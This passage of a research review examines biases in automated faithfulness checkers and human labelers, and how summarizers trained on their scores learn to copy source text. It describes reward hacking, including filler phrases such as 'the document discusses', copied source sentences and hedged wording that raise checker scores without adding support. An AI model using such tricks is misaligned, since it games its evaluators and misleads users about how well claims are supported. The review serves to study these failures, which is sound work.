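The effect was largest on WiCE, a dataset of sentences from Wikipedia. Among documents long enough to need chunking, the true positive rate fell from 84% to 63%, while the true negative rate rose from 87% to 91%. On text written from structured data, the true positive rate fell from 81% to 72%. On one of the question-answering datasets, it fell only from 94% to 92%.

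Godbole and Jia found the claims most at risk by taking each claim's ROUGE-2 precision against the whole document and subtracting its highest precision against any single chunk. A positive result means no single chunk contains all the word pairs the claim shares with the document. For claims with a positive result, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change happened less than 5% of the time on every dataset.

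The measure will miss some synthesis, because a claim that combines two distant facts entirely in new words shares no word pairs with any chunk and therefore scores zero.

A related error occurs when a checker reads only the start of a source. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* warns that cutting each passage to a fixed length makes citations appear unsupported several times as often. A model trained with such a checker could score higher by taking its claims from the opening of each source.

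Checkers can also reject claims that combine several sources. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested research agents with a pipeline that checks each claim against one cited page at a time. If a claim takes one fact from each of two pages, neither page supports all of it, and it can fail both checks. Gao and colleagues avoided this by joining all the cited passages before checking.

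This could matter for one of the main findings of Onweller and colleagues. As they raised the limit on an agent's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that the judge accepted as factually supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the fall to information overload. But longer searches may also lead an agent to combine more sources in each claim, and if so, some of the fall would come from the scoring method, though the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

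### Whether overlap causes the errors

Unlike the chunking experiment, which changed only one thing, the comparison across overlap bins used different claims in each bin. The comparison therefore shows that checkers make different mistakes at different levels of overlap, but not that overlap causes the difference.

Unsupported claims with high overlap may contain subtler errors. One wrong date in a copied sentence is hard for both people and checkers to catch, while an unsupported claim that shares few words with its source may be about a different topic. A checker could therefore do worse on the copied sentence even if it didn't use word overlap.

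Attribution checkers can miss far more subtle mismatches than obvious ones. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, AttrScore gave an average support score of 0.20 to claims paired with the wrong passages from the right paper, and 0.50 to claims that people had labelled as unsupported by a passage on the same topic. A cut-off that caught 90% of the obvious mismatches caught only 37% of the subtle ones.

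Similar doubts apply to supported claims with low overlap. Some may require an inference from the document, which is harder to verify than a change of wording. Some labels may also be wrong, which Godbole and Jia name as a possible confounder, noting that annotators sometimes had information that the checkers did not. If annotators accepted loose paraphrases too readily, some of the checkers' rejections counted as errors were in fact correct.

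The bins also mix datasets. The summarization group includes summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which tend to copy heavily, and one-sentence summaries from the BBC dataset XSum, which tend to reword. On the CNN set, GPT-4 Turbo passed 98% of supported claims but caught only 29% of unsupported ones. On XSum, it passed 72% and caught 79%. An overlap bias would produce this difference, but claim length could also contribute, because each claim in the CNN set is a whole summary of about three sentences, which gives a checker more text in which to miss an error. Some of the contrast between high and low bins may therefore come from differences between datasets.

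Checkers also seem to do more than count shared words. In the scientific claims, the claim and its passage shared on average 6.4% of their combined vocabulary when the passage supported the claim and 5.5% when it refuted it. AttrScore gave the supported claims an average score of 0.83 and the refuted ones 0.50. The small difference in overlap could explain very little of that gap.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for reliance on surface features in another way. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from features such as word overlap, with no access to the meaning of the text, and then ran it on new summaries. They called a summary easy if the network classified it correctly with high confidence, and hard if the network was confidently wrong. A copied sentence with a small error could be hard, and so could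 a faithful rewording.

All six checkers, including a judge that used GPT-4o-mini, did worse on the hard summaries. MiniCheck, the judge and a checker called UniEval held up better than the others. This result has the same weakness as the bins, though, because summaries that mislead a simple network may be difficult for other reasons.

Durmus and colleagues provide stronger causal evidence because they changed a checker instead of sorting its mistakes. They gave a classifier a second task, predicting density from its internal representation of the text, and reversed the training signal for that task. This pushed the classifier to discard information about density as it learned to judge faithfulness.

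The new checker ranked 85% of all pairs of summarization systems correctly, compared with 80% for DAE. Among systems that reworded heavily and stayed faithful, its accuracy was 59%, compared with 38% for DAE and 28% for a version of FactCC built on the same underlying model, Electra. So reliance on density probably caused some of these early checkers' ranking errors, although 59% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

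For a policy in training, the cause of a checker's errors matters most when the checker wrongly rejects claims. If checkers reject low-overlap claims because the inferences are difficult, a policy can put a simple fact in its own words with little risk, but if they reject them because the words differ from the source, every rewording is risky. Rewording a claim without changing its meaning and scoring it again can distinguish the two causes, because only the wording differs.

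### Whether newer judges differ

GPT-4 Turbo was a strong judge when Godbole and Jia tested it, but much better models now exist, including the eight judges that Leung and colleagues compared. For their benchmark, they took AI-written overviews of 25 topics, introduced errors into about 60% of the cited claims and combined the overviews into one long report. The judges made 1,248 decisions, half on whether a source was relevant to a claim and half on whether it supported the claim.

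The table covers the 624 decisions on support. The paper shows most of the error rates only in a chart, so the values here are calculated from its F1 scores, its kappas and the share of citations whose human-reviewed label was "supported" (18.4%).

| Judge | F1 | Supported citations rejected | Unsupported citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 18% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 19% | 10% |
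| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 20% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 32% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 33% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 37% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 45% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 47% | 2% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same F1 score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected more than twice as many good citations as GPT-5.4-mini, which accepted about seven times as many bad ones.

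All eight judges rejected good citations at a higher rate than they accepted bad ones. They caught nearly all of the negations and about 86% of the subtlest introduced errors, such as crediting a finding to the wrong person. Leung and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about overly strict judges than about missed fabrications.

The older checkers tended to err in the opposite direction on LLM-AggreFact, where GPT-4 Turbo passed 34% of unsupported claims and rejected 12% of supported ones, averaged over the datasets. But the two sets of claims are too different to show that judges have changed. Leung and colleagues used a single report full of deliberate errors, and two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had helped to produce the labels.

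The benchmark doesn't break down its results by word overlap, and its design also makes that breakdown hard to infer. The introduced errors changed sentences from an AI-written overview, not sentences copied from the cited pages. A judge could therefore catch nearly all of them and still miss a false claim that repeats most of its source. The high rate of false rejections could reflect a bias against rewording or strictness toward all claims.

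*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes "overlap bias", examines the word overlap between two summaries. Nine small judge models chose between a human-written summary and a model-written one. The fewer words the two summaries shared, the more the judges preferred the model's. The study did not measure how much either summary shared with the source article, so its result has no direct bearing on whether judges favour copying.

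In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) related newer judges' verdicts to overlap with the source. They collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 then judged each claim against the video's transcript, title and description. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello measured overlap as the share of a claim's noun phrases that appear word for word in that text.

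Every judge was more likely to give an unsupported verdict to claims with less overlap, in all three subjects (medicine, economics and general knowledge). The analysis controlled for the claim's length and its closeness in meaning to the transcript, among other features. The odds of an unsupported verdict were about 5 to 21 times as high for a claim with none of its noun phrases in the source as for a claim with all of them.

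Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro added details that were not in the videos, but they stress that the link is only a correlation. Judges biased against unfamiliar wording would produce the same link. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing which verdicts were wrong.

In the study's human check of 101 claims, Gemini 3 Flash marked 51 as unsupported. A human annotator agreed on 46 of them and found no other unsupported claims. Most of that judge's rejections therefore seem to reflect a real lack of support rather than an overlap bias. GPT-5.2 is harder to assess. It rejected two to three times as many claims as the other judges in the full set, mostly as overstated, and in a separate sample of 102 it rejected 12 that the annotator considered supported.

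Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello did not sort these errors by overlap, but their public data include human labels, judge verdicts and overlap scores for 203 claims. Anyone could use them to test whether the false rejections are concentrated among reworded claims, but there are so few errors that the test would detect only a large bias.

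## Scores before and after a summary is reworded

A researcher can test whether wording alone affects a checker's verdict by scoring a claim, rewording it without changing its meaning, and scoring it again. For example, "The lake was safe for swimming in early July" and "People could bathe safely in the lake at the start of July" mean the same thing, so a source supports both or neither. A checker that scores them differently is wrong about at least one. Because the test compares two versions of the same claim, differences in difficulty between claims cannot explain a change in score.

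A checker that gave every claim the same score would pass this test perfectly, so a steady score counts in a checker's favour only if the score also changes when the meaning does. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore combined harmless edits with edits that made scientific claims stronger, and had seven language-model judges rate whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Changes of format, register or word order altered the verdict 3% to 8% of the time. Removing a hedge such as "may" altered it only 21% of the time, and adding an unwarranted word such as "substantially" only 23.5%. The judges were rating overclaiming, which is a narrower question than whether a source supports a claim.

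### Six checkers and seven edits

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran the rewording test on 711 texts. Of these, 351 summarize judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, 260 summarize science fiction stories, and 100 answer questions from several computer science papers. GPT-4o separately edited each text in seven ways: paraphrasing it, replacing words with synonyms, simplifying the sentences, narrowing the vocabulary, making it more concise, introducing logically equivalent negations, and inserting a source sentence unrelated to the main ideas.

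Six checkers then scored every version from 0 to 1. SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv are built on entailment classifiers. BARTScore estimates how likely a language model is to write the summary given the source. AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck are models trained for this kind of scoring, and MiniCheck is the seven-billion-parameter version that Godbole and Jia tested.

MiniCheck took the whole document as input. For the other checkers, software found the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, added the sentences around them, and kept the highest score from any of these passages. A summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

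The table shows how each edit changed the average score on the legal summaries, where most of the largest changes occurred.

| Checker | Original score | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Simpler sentences | Narrower vocabulary | More concise | Negation | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.44 | −0.06 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.43 | +0.01 |
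| AlignScore | 0.52 | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | −0.12 | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.09 | +0.07 |

These are averages, so rises on some summaries cancel falls on others, and a small figure can hide larger changes in both directions.

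Simplifying the sentences raised the scores from AlignScore and both SummaC checkers, while making the text more concise lowered them. A likely reason is that a short sentence contains fewer facts for a single passage to support than a condensed one does. Rewarding a policy with these scores would therefore encourage it to write one fact per sentence and discourage synthesis.

### Paraphrase

On the legal summaries, paraphrasing lowered the scores from AlignScore, SummaC-Conv and BARTScore by between a quarter and nearly half. On the stories and the scientific answers, no checker's score fell by more than 0.02.

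An overlap bias could produce this pattern. Legal summaries probably stay close to the wording of the judgment, so paraphrasing them can remove more overlap than paraphrasing story summaries, which are already mostly in the summarizer's own words. But Mujahid and colleagues did not measure overlap, and there are other explanations. An everyday substitute for a legal term may not keep its precise meaning. Rewording a sentence can also change which passages the software retrieves, in which case the search is at fault rather than the checker.

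MiniCheck's average did not fall on any of the three sets. Godbole and Jia's results left open whether it rejects low-overlap claims because of their wording or because they need harder inferences. If wording were the main cause, paraphrasing should have lowered its average, so this result favours the second explanation. This evidence is weak, though, because paraphrasing a summary that is already in someone's own words may remove little overlap. Mujahid and colleagues did not start from copied sentences, so they did not test the choice a policy makes in training between a copied sentence and a reworded one.

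### Negations that keep the meaning

Adding a negation to a sentence can leave its meaning intact if something else in the sentence changes to match. Ramprasad and Wallace, whose 2024 study was the model for this one, reword "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to say that the author "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought." Edits like this lowered scores, most clearly for MiniCheck, UniEval and the language-model judge in their study.

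Mujahid and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. On the legal summaries, negation cut the scores of MiniCheck and UniEval by about half. On the stories, MiniCheck's score fell from 0.56 to 0.30 and UniEval's from 0.68 to 0.32. They conclude that even the most robust checkers struggle with logical negation.

Their own check of the edits, which used an entailment classifier to compare each rewritten sentence with the original summary, gives a reason for doubt. The classifier labelled 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, but at most about 5% of sentences for the other six edits.

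Mujahid and colleagues argue that a high rate should be expected, because the classifier checks one sentence at a time and may flag a negation even when the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. That is plausible, since such classifiers readily treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. But an example in the paper contains real reversals. The original says that data-driven neural solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewritten version says they "do not learn" from them. Elsewhere in the same text, an unsolved problem becomes a solved one. Only some of the changes work as intended, such as turning "expensive" into "not inexpensive."

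So the falling scores may be largely correct. The classifier flagged 56% of sentences in the legal summaries as contradicting the original. If all those flags were right and MiniCheck gave every flagged sentence a zero, the average would drop from 0.84 to 0.84 × 0.44 = 0.37, close to the actual 0.40. But MiniCheck and the classifier may instead share the same weakness with negation, and only people reading the sentences could determine which explanation is right.

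Whether the edits kept the meaning also affects how to interpret the steadier checkers' scores. AlignScore's average on the stories went from 0.18 to 0.20 after negation, which shows robustness if the meaning stayed the same but a failure to detect the change if it was reversed.

### An inserted source sentence

Adding a sentence from the source tests more directly whether copying raises the score. With the sentence added, AlignScore, BARTScore and both SummaC checkers gave scores 0.03 to 0.10 higher on all three sets. UniEval's scores barely changed. MiniCheck's scores fell by 0.06 on the legal summaries and rose by 0.07 on the scientific answers.

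A rise is not necessarily an error, because the source does support the new sentence and the score is an average. If a summary has n sentences with an average score of m, adding a sentence with a score of x changes the average by

(x − m) ÷ (n + 1)

The formula can be turned round to estimate how a checker scored the inserted sentence. The story summaries average 12.5 sentences. SummaC-ZS gave them 0.13 on average and 0.06 more after the insertion, so the copied sentence must have scored roughly 0.13 + 0.06 × 13.5 = 0.94. (The published figures are rounded, so this could be off by 0.1 or more.)

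Sentences from those expert-written summaries scored about 0.8 lower than a sentence copied at random from the story. Wording may not be the only reason, because a sentence that sums up several scenes may have no single passage to support it. Whatever the reason, a policy trained on this score could gain a great deal by copying.

The scientific answers do not fit the formula. They average 43 sentences, so adding one sentence with a perfect score would raise MiniCheck's average of 0.32 by only about 0.015, but the average rose by 0.07. Unless many of the answers are much shorter than average, GPT-4o must have changed more than it was asked to.

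Ramprasad and Wallace had a better comparison for the same edit. They took summaries that people had labelled as inconsistent with the source, and versions that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They could then compare the rise in score after a harmless edit with the rise after a real correction. GPT-4 made the harmless edits, which included adding the source sentence least relevant to the summary.

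An added sentence leaves the original error in place, so the summary as a whole is still unsupported. Even so:

- **QuestEval**, which generates questions and compares the answers, did not respond to corrections on average, but its score rose sharply when a source sentence was added.
- **SummaC-Conv** also gained more from the added sentence than from the correction.
- **AlignScore and UniEval** gained about as much from one as from the other.
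- **MiniCheck and the language-model judge** gained from the added sentence too, but less than from the correction.

For four of the six checkers, copying an irrelevant sentence raised the score at least as much as fixing a mistake did. Copying would also be easier for a policy, since it does not require locating the mistake.

### Raising scores with empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores without adding any facts. They took each checker's top-scoring fifth of summaries and looked for two-word sequences that were unusually common in them. From these they built the sentence fragment "the document discusses". For each checker, they also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary was correct, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

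When one of these phrases replaced the whole summary, the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck rose by more than 0.2 on average. Adding a phrase to the end of an existing summary raised them by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction did. On 115 summaries whose summarizing model was known, the phrases raised these scores three to eight times as much as switching from a small model to a large one did.

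In one example, picked for its strong effect, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the claim that water has "structural memory" and 0.98 to "The document discusses" on its own. Together they scored 0.49, the average of the two. In UniEval's example, scores of 0.48 and 0.99 also averaged to 0.74. In these cases, the combined score was higher because the empty phrase scored well and was averaged in, not because the false claim itself scored higher. A copied sentence can raise a score in the same way. AlignScore and SummaC-Conv gave their combined texts more than the average, so in those examples the phrase may also have affected how they scored the claim beside it.

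Not every filler sentence raised the scores, and a general remark about complex topics lowered all of them. The language-model judge gave lower scores to summaries with the phrases added, and when prompted for an explanation, it sometimes identified the phrase as misleading. But it gave higher scores when the entire summary was replaced with a disclaimer that interpretations may differ.

These phrases share almost no content with the source, so word overlap cannot explain their success. Copying is only one way to exploit a checker, so a developer who removed the overlap bias would still have to look for others.

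### Cautious wording in 2026 models

Later models' scores change less after rewording. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each model had to decide whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim. Every claim came with two images, the original that supports it and an altered one that refutes it. The claim's wording is the same in both cases, so it cannot affect the comparison between them.

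A language model rewrote the claims in five ways that researchers might ask for, such as to correct the grammar, persuade reviewers or sound more cautious. In two other versions, it added a single word, either a decorative one like "noteworthy" or a cautious one like "approximately."

Accuracy rarely changed. The clearest exceptions came from cautious rewriting, which lowered the share of claims judged correctly against both images from 61% to 56% for Gemma 4 31B and from 21% to 14% for InternVL3-8B.

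Wu and colleagues also ran each model ten times per claim and measured how often its answer was "supported." Cautious rewriting raised this rate in all 11 models, by 0.02 to 0.06 for claims the image supported and by 0.02 to 0.09 for claims it refuted. Inserting one cautious word also raised the rate, but by less. Correcting the grammar barely changed it, and persuasive rewriting tended to lower it for claims the image supported.

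The verdicts seldom flipped because most models gave nearly the same answer in all ten runs, so a shift of a few hundredths rarely moved a claim's score across the 0.5 cut-off. A reward based on verdicts would mostly hide the effect, but one based on the score would be slightly higher for hedged claims, whether or not they were true. Training can build on a small advantage like this if it is consistent.

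These results reveal little about copying, because the evidence was an image of a table or a figure and contained few sentences for a claim to repeat. The study is more a test of whether style affects a verdict than of whether overlap with a source text does.

### Whether the rewordings keep the meaning

Language models wrote the edits in all of these tests, and they do not always keep the meaning. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had five models paraphrase findings from scientific papers. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed more or less certainty than the original, depending on the model. Across the paper's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. GPT-5.4-mini made these comparisons, and its ratings matched the consensus of 129 human annotators better than the average annotator's did, though the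 annotators often disagreed with one another.

If a source says that a drug may cause headaches and the paraphrase says that it does, the source no longer supports the claim, and a checker should give the paraphrase a lower score. The check that Mujahid and colleagues used would probably miss this change, because it counted only contradictions, and an overly strong claim usually does not contradict the original. Some of the score drops after paraphrasing could therefore be correct. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked their edits, although they believe that errors were rare.

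How often an edit fails depends on its type. In *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), people assessed 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. They accepted 62% of DeepSeek's synonym replacements, but only 39% of its changes between active and passive voice. For GPT-4o's voice changes, the figure was 33%. The meaning survived more often than these figures suggest, because a paraphrase also had to sound natural and follow the instructions exactly, and most of the failed voice changes broke the instructions.

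In the study by Chen and colleagues, only 96 of 190 edits meant to be harmless passed human review, all of them among the 98 that changed format, register or word order. The other 92 edits added padding or elaboration, and Chen and colleagues excluded them all because the three annotators agreed too little about them. Some of the padding had added claims that were not in the evidence, such as "as is well known".

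Wu and colleagues had four researchers from their own team compare 282 rewritten claims with the originals. They judged the meaning to be the same 81.8% of the time. The rate was 90.0% for claims with a decorative word inserted, 84.5% for those with a cautious word, 78.1% for cautious rewriting and 74.5% for persuasive rewriting. Agreement between the annotators was only 0.25 by Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa, but 0.71 by Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided answers. One annotator saw a change of meaning in 5% of claims and another in 33%.

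The 78.1% rate is too low to rule out the simplest alternative explanation for the effect of cautious wording, which is that some rewrites changed the claim's meaning. The rate excludes rewrites that put a hedge in front of a number or comparison, which Wu and colleagues had set aside because "roughly 30%" is easier to support than "30%." On the remaining cautious rewrites, one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, still answered "supported" more often, by 0.055 for supported claims and 0.044 for refuted ones. The 22% of rewrites with a changed meaning would account for the whole shift if each raised the rate of "supported" answers by 0.20 to 0.25 and the others had no effect.

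## Summarizers trained on human preferences that learned to copy

If a checker gives higher scores to copied text, a policy trained on those scores may learn to copy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case at OpenAI in which the checkers were people rather than an entailment classifier. They chose the summaries they preferred, and the policy trained on their choices learned to copy whole sentences from the source.

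### How the training worked

The policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. It summarized Reddit posts and news articles. The posts came from a dataset called TL;DR, which pairs each one with the poster's own short summary. The articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the sites' highlights used as the human-written summaries.

Labelers from the company Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions were to look for useful summaries that stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own. A summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the text. The instructions did not mention copying.

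For each dataset, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which summary a labeler will pick. It gives each summary a score r, and the predicted chance that a labeler picks summary b is

P(b) = e^(r_b) ÷ (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3))

The labelers gave no reasons for their choices, so the reward model could not directly distinguish a summary they picked for its accuracy from one they picked because it was quick to check.

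The policy then wrote two million summaries during training, with the reward

R = r − β × log(π ÷ ρ)

Here π is the probability of the summary under the policy, and ρ is its probability under the starting model. The subtracted term is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model's output distribution and so keeps the text natural. When Ziegler and colleagues left it out of a related experiment that rewarded positive-sounding text, the policy produced high-scoring gibberish.

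A KL penalty of this size does little to prevent copying. Under this reward, the best possible policy gives each summary a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). Ziegler and colleagues scaled r so that the starting model's summaries had a standard deviation of 1, and they set β to 0.1 for news. If a copied summary scored one standard deviation higher than a reworded one, its relative probability would rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The penalty was even weaker on Reddit posts, where β was 0.03. Real training falls short of this optimum, but if copying reliably scored higher, the penalty could not prevent it for long.

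The labelers kept judging new summaries as the policy changed, and Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set of choices. The labelers saw copied summaries throughout training and could have chosen against them, at least until most of the four options were copies. The copying is therefore unlikely to have come from a reward model that was never trained on copied summaries.

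### What the policy learned

The table shows how often each model copied whole sentences and how many of its summaries were accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement. The copying rates come from the figures for new sentences in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same experiment. Ziegler and colleagues judged accuracy themselves, on 30 texts from each dataset. The supervised summarizer is GPT-2 trained to imitate the human-written summaries.

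| Summaries from | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on preferences | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised summarizer | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised summarizer trained on preferences | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | not reported | not reported |

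Ziegler and colleagues call the model in the second row a "smart copier" because it varied which sentences it copied. Its summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article opened with a preamble such as "Winner:". But the original GPT-2 also avoided preambles, so the researchers could not establish that the reward model had learned to reward anything beyond copying.

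Labelers then compared pairs of summaries for 1,024 texts from each dataset, with three people voting on each pair.

| Comparison | TL;DR | News |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the copier to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred the copier to the supervised summarizer trained on preferences | 80% | 74% |
| Preferred the source's first three sentences to the copier | 55% | 60% |
| Preferred the source's first three sentences to the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |

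After training on 60,000 human choices per dataset, the summarizer wrote summaries that labelers liked slightly less than the opening of the source, which can be extracted without a model.

### The effect of a supervised start

Starting preference training from the supervised summarizer instead of the original GPT-2 cut copying from 71% to 6% on TL;DR and from 98% to 30% on news. Ziegler and colleagues do not explain why. Before that training, the supervised summarizer copied at almost the same rate as the original GPT-2 on TL;DR and at twice its rate on news.

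One possible reason is that imitating human-written summaries makes the policy unlikely to copy long passages, even if it still copies single sentences. It would then rarely produce a fully copied summary for the training to reinforce, and the KL penalty for producing one would be higher. The labelers in that run were also choosing mostly between reworded summaries, so their choices would have given the reward model less information about copying.

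Labelers still preferred the copier to this model by a wide margin, so the incentive to copy remained. The supervised start seems to have kept the policy from learning to copy, but it did not make the rewording reliable. Preference training raised the number of accurate summaries only from 8 to 11 on TL;DR and from 19 to 20 on news, differences too small to mean much with 30 texts. The models that reworded often introduced errors by swapping names or merging sentences.

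### Accuracy or a quick check

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The original GPT-2 was usually wrong when it used its own words but accurate when it copied, so labelers who picked accurate summaries would often have picked copies. The accuracy counts fit this explanation well. If it is right, the labelers followed their instructions, and copying was rewarded because it produced better-supported summaries, which is one of the two gains separated in the earlier arithmetic.

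Labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, but Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with those choices. According to OpenAI's post, they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message, so better support does not explain the preference. One explanation they give is that labelers, who want to work fast, used copying as a quick check of accuracy. The post describes the labelers' rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." A labeler who follows this rule is biased toward copied text, as is a checker that relies on word overlap.

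This rule is an inference from the labelers' choices, since nobody watched them work. When choosing between four TL;DR summaries, two labelers agreed 46% of the time and two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Labelers who shared a rule of their own would produce this pattern. The support is weak because the summaries came from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied, and because the paper's main text contradicts its appendix by giving 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers.

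A follow-up at OpenAI casts doubt on part of the argument. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained and monitored their labelers much more closely, but these labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. On average, they rated the first three sentences 6.2 out of 7 and the human-written summaries 5.5, or 5.7 and 5.5 after an adjustment for length.

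Stiennon and colleagues reviewed 143 of these comparisons and found 20 where the labeler had rated the copied opening at least three points higher. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it added information not in the article. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the ratings were reasonable. A careful reader could therefore have good reason to prefer the copied text when the source is a news article.

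The case for a shortcut is stronger on Reddit posts, which often open with background. In one post from the follow-up, the writer has made a mistake at work and is afraid of the boss. The first two sentences give both people's ages and explain that the writer has two jobs. As a summary, those sentences received 7 out of 7 for accuracy but only 3 overall, while the writer's own summary received 6 overall. Simple copying generally did poorly on TL;DR in 2020, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred the first three sentences to the writer's summary 97% of the time.

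Some of that difference comes from the data. Stiennon and colleagues had filtered out very short summaries, while one of the 2019 summaries reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could prefer three copied sentences to that without relying on a shortcut. Still, bad summaries would have to be extremely common to explain the 97% figure on their own, so both explanations are probably partly right.

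### Why human checkers match words

Copied sentences are easier to check because a reader can search the source for their words. According to *LongEval* (2023), a study of how people judge the faithfulness of long summaries, nearly all annotators used "Ctrl+F" to look for keywords in the source. Software also highlighted possibly relevant passages, which helped mainly with summaries that were mostly correct or copied almost word for word.

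*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) measured how long 31 annotators took to check whether cited passages supported the sentences in AI-written answers. Some answers were mostly marked quotations, and a language model had reworded others while trying to keep the same information. The reworded sentences took over 40% longer to check. They had slightly more citations each (1.33 compared with 1.19), which may explain a little of the extra time. A labeler who is paid by the task or has a quota therefore has a reason to favour copies, even if they don't like them.

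People may also judge summaries by different standards than they use when writing them. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), one annotator who had written summaries largely in their own words preferred an OpenAI model's summaries 57% of the time, although the model copied much more.

Besides matching words, people judging a summary may take the shortcut of averaging over its sentences. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models rate each sentence of summaries that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The human labels matched the average of the sentence ratings more closely than the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. A summarizer trained on such labels could learn to offset a false sentence with copied ones.

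Shortcuts in human judgment also affect how checkers are evaluated. Researchers measure a checker's errors against human labels, so if the labelers accepted copied claims too readily, a checker with the same bias would look accurate. A test for overlap bias needs labels from people who were told to compare meanings and had time to do it.

### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues tried to obtain such labels. They stopped collecting choices during training and worked in large batches, which left time for quality control. They trained new labelers on shared examples, explained which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and dismissed the lowest performers. According to OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors received an hourly wage regardless of how many summaries they judged, which removed one reason to rush.

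Before seeing the post, each labeler also had to write down what they understood from each summary. Stiennon and colleagues wanted this step to expose ambiguous summaries. The step probably also made it harder to choose by matching words alone, since labelers had to think about the meaning before they could search the post.

Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019 because they come from choices between two summaries, where guessing would produce 50% agreement.

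The new summarizers, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, were trained only on Reddit posts. To measure copying, Stiennon and colleagues found the longest series of two-word sequences that appears in the same order in the summary and the source, allowing gaps. They then divided the length of that series by the number of two-word sequences in the summary.

| Model | Size | TL;DR | News |
|---|---|---|---|
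| Before any summary training | 1.3 billion | 66.7% | 76.3% |
| Supervised summarizer | 1.3 billion | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| Then trained on preferences | 1.3 billion | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| Before any summary training | 6.7 billion | 61.4% | 76.2% |
| Supervised summarizer | 6.7 billion | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| Then trained on preferences | 6.7 billion | 46.0% | 51.2% |

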